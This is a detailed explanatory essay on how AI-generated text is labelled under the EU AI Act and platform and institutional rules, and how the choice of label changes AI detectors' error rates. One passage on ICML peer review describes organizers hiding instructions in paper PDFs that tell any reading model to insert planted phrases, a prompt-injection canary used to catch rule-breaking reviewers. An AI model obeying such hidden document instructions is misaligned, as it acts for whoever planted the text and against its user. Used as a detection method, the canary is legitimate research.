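Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or manipulate, and to give the public a way to check for it. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organizations that use an AI system professionally, to tell readers when text they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest was generated or manipulated by AI. Deployers don't have to disclose this if a person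 has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Article 50(2) depends on machine origin, with an exception for small edits, while the text rule in Article 50(4) depends on human control. Suppose a news site has a model write a report on the council's decision to cut the night buses, and an editor checks every claim against the minutes and publishes it unchanged. The model's provider has to mark the text because a machine generated it, but the site doesn't have to label it because a person reviewed it. Software that looks for the mark will identify the article as AI-generated, but readers will see no label. If the editor had skipped the check, the site would have had to label the same text.

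Article 50(4) applies a different test to pictures, sound and video. Deployers must label deepfakes, meaning content that resembles real or plausible people, places or events closely enough that someone could mistake it for authentic. An AI video of a politician giving a speech qualifies, but one of talking mice does not, even if a machine made both from start to finish. An editor's approval does not remove the duty to label a deepfake.

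The duties began on 2 August 2026, except that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of detailed guidelines on 20 July, leaving formal adoption until all the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

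### Where standard editing ends

The guidelines annexed to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) confirm that partly machine-made content can need a mark. For example, a photograph can count if a model has added one person to it. There is no minimum share of machine-made material. The limit depends on the kind of change, because Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

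| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling, and minor polishing that leaves the style alone | Paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarizing a text |
| Transcribing a conversation | Imitating a specific person's voice realistically |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye from a photograph | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects so that the meaning changes |
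| Turning a black-and-white picture into a color one | Changing color or contrast so drastically that the message changes |

This test catches edits that word counts miss. Replacing "because" with "although" in the student's sentence about the night buses is not standard editing, and neither is cutting every caveat from an essay. Moving the clause about ridership to the front would probably be exempt.

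Style is harder to judge. Read literally, a change of style alone meets the test, but the example of a rewrite that needs a mark changes style, structure and meaning together. Using a model to polish a plain paragraph without changing its claims falls somewhere between the two. Detectors might help. If Pangram classifies a text as human before a polish and AI afterwards, as it presumably would have with the article that Elena Vicario polished, it is hard to argue that the style stayed the same. Resemblance to machine writing would then be evidence of what the edit did, without being the definition of AI.

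A chatbot's provider can apply the test better than a teacher can, because it has both the pasted draft and the reply. But it sees only its own step. The draft might have come from another company's chatbot, and ten minor edits in a row, each exempt, might add up to a rewrite. The European Commission asks for case-by-case assessment and doesn't require providers to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

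Two exclusions affect cases from earlier sections. Source code and its comments need no mark, even if a person will read them. The Commission reasons that code exists for a computer to run, and the Act aims to protect people from deception. A company could therefore merge a million lines written by Claude without marking any. Translations are also exempt, so the Polish essay that a model translated into English needs no mark.

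#### What the mark can show

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, requires watermarks on free-form text only above 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Metadata is poorly suited to text, so the watermark is the only marking. Anyone who builds an essay from AI suggestions of a sentence or two, as many writers in AITDNA did, could end up with a largely machine-written text and no watermark.

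Longer replies may instead be marked unnecessarily. The law doesn't require a mark when a chatbot fixes the spelling in a 500-word draft, but a provider may find it simpler to watermark every long reply than to judge each edit. The watermark would be weak in that case, because a model copying a draft with a few corrections makes hardly any word choices that a watermark could influence. It would be stronger after a full rewrite. Text D has a strong watermark when the model drafts it but may lose it as the person rewrites the sentences.

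Even a perfect mark would not distinguish C, where a person supplied every claim, from E. The Commission adds that the marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

### What counts as a person's review

The text exemption in Article 50(4) requires human review, which the guidelines define as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgment. The review must at least include fact-checking. Running a spell-check, having an editorial policy, approving a text without engaging with it, or having a second AI system check the first doesn't count. The person or organization with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers must be able to find out who that is.

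The exemption lapses if someone has a model make substantive changes to an article after an editor signs it off. If the editor of the bus report approves it at noon, and at one o'clock a colleague has a model shorten it and publishes the result, the article needs a label. If the colleague had done this in the morning and the editor had checked and approved the shorter version, it would not need one, although readers would see the same words. The rule is sensible, because a model that shortens a report can drop a qualification that the editor relied on. It also means that nobody can work out the correct label from the finished text.

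Translation shows how the two paragraphs differ. The European Commission's examples of text exempt from the visible label include an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, provided that a person has reviewed the translation. This exemption would be unnecessary if translation never counted as AI-generated or manipulated text. So the same translated article appears to need a visible label if nobody checks it, even though it needs no machine-readable mark. The two paragraphs protect against different things, since somebody has to verify that a translation is faithful to its author's meaning.

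A reader can't see whether a review took place, and regulators may struggle to find out. Freshfields notes that signatories of the Code must name the responsible person and document how they organize reviews, but don't have to record each review. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) points out that media companies can use their existing editorial procedures. The exemption relies on publishers' liability. In a guide cited by PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, product manager Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa warns publishers that claiming the exemption means accepting full responsibility for errors. She advises them to write down who reviewed each text, when, and why that person was qualified.

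The NeurIPS chairs faced the same difficulty and excluded papers like text C. The EU exempts text C from disclosure because someone is responsible for it. This exemption works better for a newspaper with an address and assets than it would for thousands of anonymous submissions.

### From two categories to three icons

The first draft of the Code, published in December 2025, would have made deployers disclose how much AI had contributed. Ashurst's *Transparency of AI-generated content* describes two categories. Content was "fully AI-generated" if a system produced it without any authentic input by a human author, such as a picture made from a prompt, and "AI-assisted" if people and AI had both contributed. These shared terms were meant to give the same work the same description on every platform. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* reports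 that the drafters also expected to develop an interactive icon showing which elements AI had generated or altered.

The categories did not match what readers might worry about. The examples of "AI-assisted" content included replacing a face or a voice and writing in a specific person's style. A forged video of a real politician could therefore have carried a milder label than a harmless poster made from a prompt. The passages that models wrote for Epoch AI in particular authors' styles might have counted as "assisted" even though no person wrote any of the text.

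The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced in March that the drafters had removed the distinction as part of a simpler and more flexible section on labels. The final Code, which the Commission published on 10 June, also omits it, so a deployer who has to disclose AI involvement has to state only that AI was involved.

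Three optional icons preserve part of the distinction. PPC Land describes a basic "AI" icon, one for content that AI created entirely without human editorial control, and one for existing human-made content that someone partly modified with AI. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the Commission's user tests recognized the basic icon more easily when it came with a word such as "modified". PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* stresses that the icons cover only the visible labels under Article 50(4), not every transparency duty in the Act.

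The "modified" icon fits text B, if the polish was heavy enough to count, and the "generated" icon fits E. Neither fits C, which a machine wrote under a person's control, or D, a machine's text that a person modified. C and D could both use the basic icon, which doesn't indicate the proportions of human and machine work.

Copyright gives publishers a reason to prefer the vaguer icon. The law firm Bird & Bird, whose analysis PPC Land summarizes, says "generated" may imply that a work has no human author and therefore no copyright. A rule that required people to choose between "generated" and "modified" would have made them provide evidence that could be used against their ownership claims.

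### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already had problems with a label that was stronger than its evidence supported. In April 2024 it announced a "Made with AI" label for images, video and audio, which it began applying in May. It applied the label when uploaders disclosed that they had used AI, or when the file carried one of the technical signals, such as signed metadata, that other companies had agreed to attach to AI-generated images.

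Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on one of his pictures of a basketball game and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused it. The photography site PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny speck was enough to trigger the label, while an ordinary retouching brush could remove the same speck without triggering it. Two nearly identical photographs could therefore be labeled differently because of the editing tool, and a model-generated picture stripped of its metadata could go unlabeled.

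The signal correctly recorded that someone had used a generative tool, but the label "Made with AI" was a mistake because viewers took it to mean that a machine had created the picture. Meta's system was accurate under the rule "any generative tool touched this file", but every retouched photograph it labeled was a false positive under the viewers' interpretation.

In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. The new wording made a weaker claim, but the same photographs were still labeled. In September Meta moved the notice to the post's menu for content that its signals identified as edited with AI, and kept a visible label on fully generated content. The metadata standards already had separate terms for a picture made entirely by a model and one that combines a model's work with other material, so the information needed to make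 this distinction had been available from the start.

The EU's guidelines would have spared the photographers. They list removing dust spots caused by a dirty lens as standard editing. Editing out a passer-by usually doesn't turn a picture into a deepfake either, but substantially changing the background of a news photograph could. The same tool can make all three edits, so a record of the tool can't settle whether the result is a deepfake. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) expects the boundary between deepfakes and ordinary editing to stay uncertain until regulators start to decide cases.

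### Rules at publishers, universities and Wikipedia

**Amazon.** Since September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, has required authors to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations. Its guidelines count content as generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted, and needs no disclosure, if the author created it and used AI to refine it or check it for errors. Taking ideas from a chatbot and writing the book alone also counts as assisted. The distinction depends on who produced the first version of the words, so an author need not disclose that a model polished their own draft from end to end. The EU, unlike Amazon, exempts AI translations from its marking requirement.

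The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Authors sign an agreement that people wrote the text of the book, apart from trivial amounts, but they may use AI for research or to check spelling and grammar. Like Amazon, the Guild doesn't ask where the ideas came from, so a novelist could take the whole plot from a chatbot and still use the mark. Unlike the other labels, this one goes on human work, so an author who doesn't apply for it has admitted nothing and, unlike one who omits a required AI label, has broken no rule.

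**Stanford.** Stanford University's guidance from February 2023 treats help from generative AI like help from another person, unless an instructor says otherwise. Students may not use AI to substantially complete an assignment, and should acknowledge any use that is more than incidental. Because the rule concerns the help a student received, it covers ideas as well as words. A student who gets an essay's argument from a chatbot but writes every sentence alone should acknowledge the help, even though Amazon would not require its disclosure. The comparison with another person also helps instructors handle new cases, since most of them already know whether a roommate may proofread an essay or suggest its thesis.

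**Peer review.** The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, requires reviewers to read the paper and produce the content and argument of the review themselves. They may use a model to paraphrase what they have written, but not to write the first draft. The rule therefore depends on both who decides the substance and who writes first. ICML, a machine-learning conference, had two policies in 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use models to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper for them. A reviewer who had a model correct a review's grammar would have broken the first policy but not the second.

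In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule for quickly deleting pages that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed. The evidence has to be visible, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the article or references to works that don't exist. These are signs that nobody checked the page as well as signs that a model wrote it, because anyone who had read it properly would have removed them. A classifier's score would not have shown the lack of review. In March 2026 the editors prohibited the use of models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for basic copyediting of an editor's own writing, which the editor must check, and for translation under certain conditions. The newer rule depends on what the model wrote, so an editor who verifies every sentence of a generated article now breaks it too.

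### The five texts under these rules

In the table, "yes" means that the text counts as AI work under the rule, whether the consequence is a mark, a disclosure or a ban. The AI Act entries apply to text that a professional publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the other entries apply to the kind of text each institution handles.

| Rule | Property it uses | A | B | C | D | E |
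|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, machine-readable mark | Machine origin beyond standard editing | No | If the polish changed meaning, style or intent | Yes | Yes, on the model's draft | Yes |
| AI Act, visible label for text | Human review and responsibility | No | Only if the polish was substantive and nobody reviewed it | No, if the person checked the facts | Yes, unless the rewriter also checked the facts | Yes |
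| Amazon | Who produced the first version | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authors Guild | Origin of the words | No | No, if the changes were minor | Yes | Probably, since some machine sentences remain | Yes |
| Stanford | Help received | No | Acknowledge it if more than incidental | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Computational linguistics reviews | Who supplied the argument and first draft | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
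| Wikipedia, 2026 | What the model wrote or rewrote | No | No, if it only copyedited | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person wrote most of Text D's final sentences, so it would count as mostly human under a word count and the person would own the copyright in those sentences, but hardly any of these institutions would accept it as human work. They care about where a text started or whether the person checked it, and rewriting sentences doesn't change where the text started or guarantee that the person checked it. Text C fares better only under the visible label. Nearly all the other rules disregard the person's control of the claims once a model has written the prose.

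None of the seven rules uses a percentage. Detector makers and researchers label documents by whether the AI share exceeds 50%, or by how many windows of text a classifier flags. Institutions then use those scores to enforce rules that depend on what order the text was produced in, what type of edit was made or whether a person reviewed it. A score of 60% doesn't show whether a writer has broken any of these rules.

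### Broad labels and narrow ones

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, stated the principle behind broad labels when the Code came out, saying that Europeans have a right to know whether content "has been made or altered by AI" (eWeek, *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*). A broad label respects that right without asking the publisher to judge how much AI involvement matters. It is also harder to evade, because the publisher can't avoid it by claiming a review that nobody witnessed. And it serves readers who object to machine writing even when an editor has checked the facts, such as people who buy novels to support novelists.

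A broad label soon covers everything. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a month. Software corrects the grammar in all of them, a model drafts 100, and the newspaper publishes 5 of those drafts without review. A label for any use of AI would go on all 1,000 articles, so readers couldn't use it to tell them apart. A label for machine drafts would go on 100 articles, and a label for unreviewed machine text would go on 5. The last label would be most useful to a reader worried about invented facts.

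Readers may take the narrow label to mean that the other 995 articles are human-written, which is wrong for 95 of them. Using the label also amounts to admitting that the newspaper published something without checking it, so the publishers who most need the label have the strongest reason to leave it off. Article 50(4) relies on fines and editorial liability to overcome that incentive, and regulators have had only four months to enforce it.

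Broad labels also hurt honest people. A label that doesn't separate a grammar check from a generated article lets readers assume that AI made the whole work, as Instagram's users did with retouched photographs. Readers tend to be more forgiving when AI contributed less than half of a text, but an "AI" icon doesn't show how much it contributed. A writer who expects to lose readers over a corrected comma has a reason to stop disclosing, and the label would then apply mostly to people who follow rules closely.

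The EU's arrangement is a reasonable compromise for news. Software can detect, in broad terms, that text came from a machine, and readers see a warning where nobody has taken responsibility for the content. But this suits readers who care about accuracy better than those who care about who did the writing, who must find a detection tool and check the article themselves. The absence of a machine-readable mark also doesn't show that a person wrote something alone, because short suggestions and translations can go unmarked.

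## How the choice of label changes error rates

A detector flags the same texts whichever rule an institution has adopted, but the rule determines which of those flags are errors. The same software can therefore have a low error rate at one college and a high one at another.

### One detector, four labels

Suppose a college receives 1,000 essays and has complete logs of how its students produced them. The essays fall into the five types of text, and the college runs them all through one detector at one setting.

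| Text | How it came about | Essays | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person wrote it alone | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| B | A person wrote it and AI polished it | 250 | 30% | 75 |
| C | AI wrote it from a person's outline, and the person checked it | 150 | 90% | 135 |
| D | AI drafted it and a person rewrote most sentences | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| E | AI wrote it and nobody read it | 100 | 98% | 98 |
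| All | | 1,000 | 35.6% | 356 |

The college can't calculate an error rate until it decides which essays count as AI. These are the detector's scores under four possible rules. Prevalence means the share of essays that count as AI.

| An essay counts as AI if | Texts | Prevalence | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the student used AI at all | B, C, D, E | 60% | 2.0% | 58.0% | 97.8% |
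| AI produced most of the final words | C, E | 25% | 16.4% | 93.2% | 65.4% |
| AI wrote the first draft | C, D, E | 35% | 12.8% | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| no person decided or checked the substance | E | 10% | 28.7% | 98.0% | 27.5% |

The rule about final words counts 750 essays as human, and the detector flags 123 of them (8 + 75 + 40), a false positive rate of 16.4%. It also flags 233 of the 250 essays that count as AI, a recall of 93.2%. Those 233 make up 65.4% of all 356 flags, which is the detector's precision under this rule.

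For the mixed cases, the rule about final words assumes that polishing replaced less than half of the words in B, and the rule about substance assumes that the students who rewrote D checked its claims as they went. If they only improved the style, D also counts as AI under the rule about substance, which raises precision to 38.8% and lowers recall to 69%.

Which students are wrongly accused depends on the rule. If the college bans all AI use, it wrongly accuses only the 8 students who wrote alone, but it misses 252 who did use AI, 175 of them for polishing. If it goes by final words, it wrongly accuses 123 students, including 75 who only had their own drafts polished and 40 who rewrote a machine's draft. If it goes by first drafts, those 40 count as correctly caught. If it goes by substance, it wrongly accuses 258 students. More than half of them are the 135 who planned their essays and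 checked the result, whom the other three rules count as correctly caught.

A company selling this detector could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 98%, its scores on a benchmark that contains only A and E. Detectors do best on unmixed text like this, and the scores don't measure how the detector performs on the other 500 essays.

With mixed work, a detector's false positive rate depends on how much of each type of work there is. People often treat this rate as fixed, unlike precision, which changes with the base rate. Suppose that next year 250 of the students who used to write alone have their drafts polished, so that there are 150 essays of type A and 500 of type B. Under the rule about final words, 750 essays still count as human, but the detector now flags 193 of them. Its false positive rate rises from 16.4% to 25.7%, even though neither the detector nor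 the rule has changed.

### Real flag rates for polished text

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* gives real flag rates for texts like B and C. The researchers took 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish some of them, expand the main points of others into full reviews, and write more reviews from scratch. These are the results for the polished reviews in the harder part of the collection, which uses newer models and more varied prompts.

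| Verdict on polished reviews | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Mixed | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Human | 74.7% | 10.5% |

If a conference allows polishing and punishes only "AI" verdicts, the two detectors have similar false positive rates, 3.1% and 3.4%. A conference that bans all AI use would presumably punish "Mixed" verdicts too, in which case Pangram misses 74.7% of the violations and GPTZero misses 10.5%. GPTZero still isn't the clear choice for that conference, because it classified 1% of the wholly human reviews as AI, while Pangram flagged none.

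The reviews that models expanded from a person's main points resemble text C. On average, the models turned 163 words of points into 679 words of review, and Pangram classified 92.6% of the results as AI. The study counts those verdicts as correct because a reviewer who does this breaks a rule that allows only polishing. If the label depended on whether the reviewer had supplied the assessment, that 92.6% would be closer to a false positive rate, though not exactly one, since the models had also seen the paper under review and could have added their own criticisms.

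The error rate also depends on which chatbot did the polishing. Pangram classified 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. For GPTZero the figures were 1.3% and 9.2%. Two reviewers who follow the same rule equally carefully can therefore face very different risks of being accused if they use different chatbots.

According to the study, NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so a 3% false positive rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. This worst case assumes that every reviewer used AI to polish their reviews and broke no rule. If a quarter of them did, Pangram's false positive rate would produce about 580 wrongful accusations, which is still far too many for a process that can lead to the rejection of reviewers' own papers.

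These reviews average about 350 words, so most of them fit into one of Pangram's default windows, and the study warns against applying the 3% to whole papers. If errors in different windows were independent, the chance that a polished paper of ten windows would have five or more flagged would be about six in a million. If the errors come from an author's style or choice of chatbot, they will recur throughout the paper, and the rate for papers could be much closer to 3%. Labeling whole papers instead of single windows can therefore change the error rate by a factor of thousands, depending on how correlated the errors within a paper are, which can't be measured from these reviews.

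### Ten detectors on one set of texts

AITDNA, the logged co-writing dataset, allows a test closer to the college's. Dycke and colleagues labeled its texts in several ways and scored ten detectors (eight open ones, plus Pangram and GPTZero) against each set of labels.

| Label | F1: Pangram | F1: GPTZero | F1: median of ten | False positives: Pangram | False positives: GPTZero | False positives: median of ten |
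|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document, at least 50% AI tokens | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.743 | 15.5% | 11.5% | 99.3% |
| Sentence, at least 50% AI tokens | 0.850 | 0.869 | 0.688 | 33.5% | 18.1% | 99.8% |
| Membership (word pairs absent from the human texts) | 0.743 | 0.726 | 0.594 | 41.9% | 37.1% | 98.8% |
| Content (machine sentences that carry a key idea or answer the question) | 0.436 | 0.448 | 0.537 | 56.1% | 50.0% | 83.5% |
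| Intent (machine sentences not from a polishing request) | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.447 | 60.1% | 54.3% | 77.9% |

On whole documents, the median F1 was 0.743, the same score a detector would get by labeling every text "AI". The scores match because most of the open detectors flagged nearly every text, as the median false positive rate shows.

Pangram had a false positive rate of 15.5% on documents, but it flagged none of the trusted human documents in the tests by Desai and colleagues. The label explains most of the difference. At a threshold of 50%, about 148 of the 362 texts count as human, but people wrote only 95 of those alone. In the other 53 or so, a model produced up to half of the words. Dycke and colleagues also counted every verdict other than "human" as "AI", so a correct verdict of "mixed" on a text that was 40% machine-written was recorded as a false positive. A rate of 15.5% corresponds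 to about 23 texts, and the co-written ones could easily account for all of them.

The small sample also makes the comparison between the two commercial tools uncertain. GPTZero's 11.5% is 17 of 148 texts, only six fewer than Pangram's count, and Pangram's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 10% to 22%. To test whether a collection of this size gives stable results, Dycke and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of the same size from the larger CoAuthor dataset. The eight open detectors scored about the same on the subsets as on the full data, with one exception among the F1 scores. The test didn't include the commercial detectors.

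GPTZero's scores on sentences are probably too low. It gives no verdict on some sentences, such as very short ones, and the test counted each of these as an error. But an "uncertain" result doesn't lead to a false accusation if the teacher who reads it takes no action.

The membership result is partly due to how the label works. AITDNA's 95 human-only texts are the reference corpus, so they automatically get the label "human". This gives a detector that recognizes unaided human writing many easy texts to classify, which helps explain why Pangram and GPTZero beat the open detectors here.

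Pangram flags the same sentences whether Dycke and colleagues apply the sentence, content or intent label. The intent label counts machine sentences that came from a request to polish as human. Pangram had correctly detected machine wording in many of these sentences, but those detections now count as false positives, and its false positive rate rises from 33.5% to 60.1%.

The size of the drop in F1 is harder to trust. ADAL, one of the open detectors, flagged 99.9% of the sentences that count as human under the intent label and still got an F1 of 0.567. If the scores pool all the sentences, ADAL could get that F1 only if the intent rule forbids at least 40% of the sentences. Pangram's scores under the sentence label imply that it finds about 96% of machine sentences, so with 40% forbidden its F1 would be above 0.6, but the published figure is 0.250. If the rule forbids about 10%, that would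 fit Pangram's figures but not ADAL's. Perhaps the researchers scored the open and commercial detectors on different sets of sentences. Until someone explains the mismatch, the fact that weak open detectors outscored Pangram and GPTZero on intent and content is poor evidence about either group.

### Moving the threshold

Dycke and colleagues also rescored one open detector, Likelihood, which measures how probable a text's words are under a language model. They varied the threshold τ for labeling a whole document AI from 10% to 90% machine words, and they consider anything from 10% to 50% a plausible policy. Within that plausible range, the detector's F1 varied by at least 0.07 on every dataset and by as much as 0.8 on SenDetEx. Most SenDetEx texts contain less than 40% machine words, so a 10% threshold labels far more of them AI than a 50% threshold does.

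Likelihood's false positive rate fell on all six datasets as the labeling threshold rose. But the college's detector had a higher false positive rate after the college switched from banning all AI use to counting final words, which moved polished and rewritten essays into the human group. The rate can fall only if a detector flags the added texts less often than the texts already in the human group, even though the added texts contain more machine words. Likelihood may do this, or the researchers may have reset its cutoff at each step. Either way, its curve is a poor guide to the results for Pangram or GPTZero, which the researchers left out of the sweep.

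Agreeing on one threshold doesn't settle which detector is best. Even with τ set at 50% for every dataset, the ranking of detectors by AUROC changed from one dataset to another. Log Rank, in the table below, uses word probabilities, as Likelihood does. TMR and moBERT are trained classifiers.

| Dataset | Best of eight open detectors | Log Rank | TMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITDNA | Log Rank | 0.825 | 0.779 |
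| CoAuthor | Likelihood (0.702) | 0.693 | 0.564 |
| SenDetEx | TMR | 0.548 | 0.645 |
| BD | moBERT (0.731) | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| DetectRL (polished texts) | TMR | 0.573 | 0.787 |
| MixSet | TMR | 0.477 | 0.663 |

Log Rank performs best on AITDNA but worse than chance on MixSet. Some of the trained classifiers' success may come from prior exposure to the test data, because BD and DetectRL overlap with moBERT's training data. The two commercial detectors weren't tested on all six datasets because that would have cost more than $1,500, so the table doesn't show whether they would have stayed ahead.

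Much of this doesn't show up in F1 scores. On AITDNA, ADAL has an AUROC of 0.235, so it usually gives a human text a higher AI score than a machine text. Its F1 is still 0.743 because it flags every text as AI.

The threshold τ is part of the definition of the ground truth. Detectors have separate settings, such as Pangram's window size, that change what gets flagged. The NeurIPS chairs switched to smaller windows but had no records of how the submissions were produced, so they couldn't calculate an error rate for either window size.

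The cutoffs for rejecting a paper depended on other evidence. A score of 90% or more was enough by itself to reject 77 papers. Another 79 were rejected at 80% or more because an author had submitted several papers alone or had another rejection, and 22 at 50% or more because the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. For 123 papers that scored between 80% and 90%, authors could appeal by producing a version history. Two papers with the same score could therefore be treated differently, which is reasonable if the score is only one piece of evidence.

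The chairs also tested uses that their policy allows, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, on ten human passages of 100 words. Pangram flagged none of the results. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such passages would still flag none of the ten about one time in eighteen.

### How common AI writing appears to be

Newspapers and institutions often quote the share of texts that a detector flags as if it were the share that AI wrote. At the college, the detector flags 35.6% of the essays, which is close to the 35% whose first draft came from AI, but only because 83 false alarms nearly cancel 77 misses.

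Epidemiologists correct for such errors when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. If $q$ is the share flagged, $f$ the false positive rate and $r$ the recall, the prevalence is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

If the label is any use of AI, correcting for the detector's errors gives (35.6 − 2.0)/(58.0 − 2.0), or 60%. If the label is essays whose substance nobody checked, it gives (35.6 − 28.7)/(98.0 − 28.7), or 10%. Both answers are right for their labels, so people still have to choose which label to use. The correction also requires error rates from a collection with the same mixture of polished, rewritten and generated texts. The college in this example is invented, and hardly anyone has such rates in practice.

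#### Japanese grant abstracts

Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, show how far two methods can disagree about the same texts. They examined abstracts of projects funded by KAKENHI, Japan's main system of public research grants. The sample has about 12,000 projects a year for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, in a category that covers most academic fields. They count only text generation as AI use, because a finished abstract gives no sign of other uses. A researcher who worked out the whole project with a chatbot but wrote the abstract alone counts as a non-user.

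Their main method is a classifier trained on abstracts from 2018 to 2021 and on machine-written counterparts. To make the counterparts, they had Claude reduce each abstract to bullet points and two open models turn the points back into prose. All the AI examples therefore resemble text C, and none is a polished human draft like text B. The classifier labeled 0.7% of the abstracts from 2022 as AI and 19.2% of those from 2026.

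The second method treats each abstract as a blend of two vocabularies, one typical of people and one typical of models, and finds the AI proportion that best explains its words. On texts of known origin, the average AI proportion was 0.149 for human texts and 0.888 for machine texts. Reading the average as the share of abstracts written by AI would therefore give about 15% even if people had written them all. Counting every abstract with a proportion of at least 0.5 as AI gives a share of 13.7% for 2022 and 37.3% for 2026. Researchers wrote the 2022 abstracts before ChatGPT came out, so nearly all of that 13.7% must be false positives.

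The correction formula narrows the gap between the two methods' estimates for 2026 from 18 percentage points to 10. The correction assumes that nobody used AI in 2022, so that each method's rate for that year is its false positive rate, and it uses recall from the researchers' own tests (99.9% for the classifier and 95.3% for the vocabulary method). The corrected estimates are 18.7% for the classifier and 28.9% for the vocabulary method. Some of the remaining gap may come from abstracts that people wrote and AI revised, since a two-way classifier must put each of these in one class, whereas a blend can represent both contributions.

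Both methods show the same trend, with little change until 2024, a rise in 2025 and a much steeper one in 2026. A steady false positive rate mostly cancels out when years are compared, so the evidence for the increase is much better than the evidence for the level in any one year. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura warn against reading the vocabulary method's figures as rates of AI use.

#### Peer reviews

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram analyzed 75,800 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR. It classified 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. Both numbers come from one detector and one set of reviews. The study of polished reviews gives reason to doubt even the 21%, because Pangram classifies most reviews that a model expanded from a person's points as AI, not as mixed. The 21% therefore probably includes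 reviews by people who formed their own opinion and had a model write it up.

ICML banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures of how many of them broke the ban.

| Measure | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Reviews containing phrases planted by the organizers | 1.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted using a language model | 22.5% |
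| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | about 48% |

The organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF for any model reading it to include two specific phrases in its output. They drew the phrases from a list of about 170,000 and estimated the chance of any accidental match among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. This method has almost no false positives, but it detects only reviewers who gave a model the PDF and left the phrases in the review.

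The admissions come from an anonymous survey in which 732 respondents said they had been under the ban. Admitted use should be the highest of the three figures because it includes using a model just to understand a paper, which leaves no trace in the review, but it is less than half of Pangram's figure. Some reviewers may not have admitted what they did, and the survey left out people the organizers had already caught. Pangram's 48% may also include permitted use. ICML's ban exempted ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, and in the study of polished reviews, Pangram labeled 11 of 100 human reviews "mixed" after the researchers had accepted all of Grammarly's corrections.

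Among survey respondents under ICML's other policy, which allowed limited help, 91.5% said they had used a model and 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having it suggest a paper's weaknesses. A news report on AI in peer review could use either number.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers who would accept either policy to work with or without the ban. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of the others. Pangram's mistakes should affect both groups in much the same way, so, as with the Japanese abstracts, the difference between the groups is more reliable than either percentage. The difference of 13 percentage points is good evidence that the ban changed what reviewers did, though Pangram still didn't classify about half of the reviews written under it as human-written.

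### What a detector's report has to state

In the public record for AITDNA, Dycke and colleagues state the default rule behind each set of labels, including the threshold and the reference corpus. Few published accuracy figures come with that much detail. To interpret one, a reader needs to know:

- the unit that receives a verdict, since an error rate for windows or sentences can't simply carry over to documents;
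- the label rule, including its threshold and its treatment of words that a model corrected;
- how the testers learned who wrote what, for example from logs, prompts, dates or the writers' own statements;
- how they scored "mixed" verdicts and refusals to answer;
- the detector's version, cutoff and window size;
- which models and instructions produced the machine text, since Pangram's false positive rate on polished reviews ranged from 0.5% to 5.5% depending on the chatbot;
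- how many texts of each kind the test contained, and what share of each kind the detector flagged.

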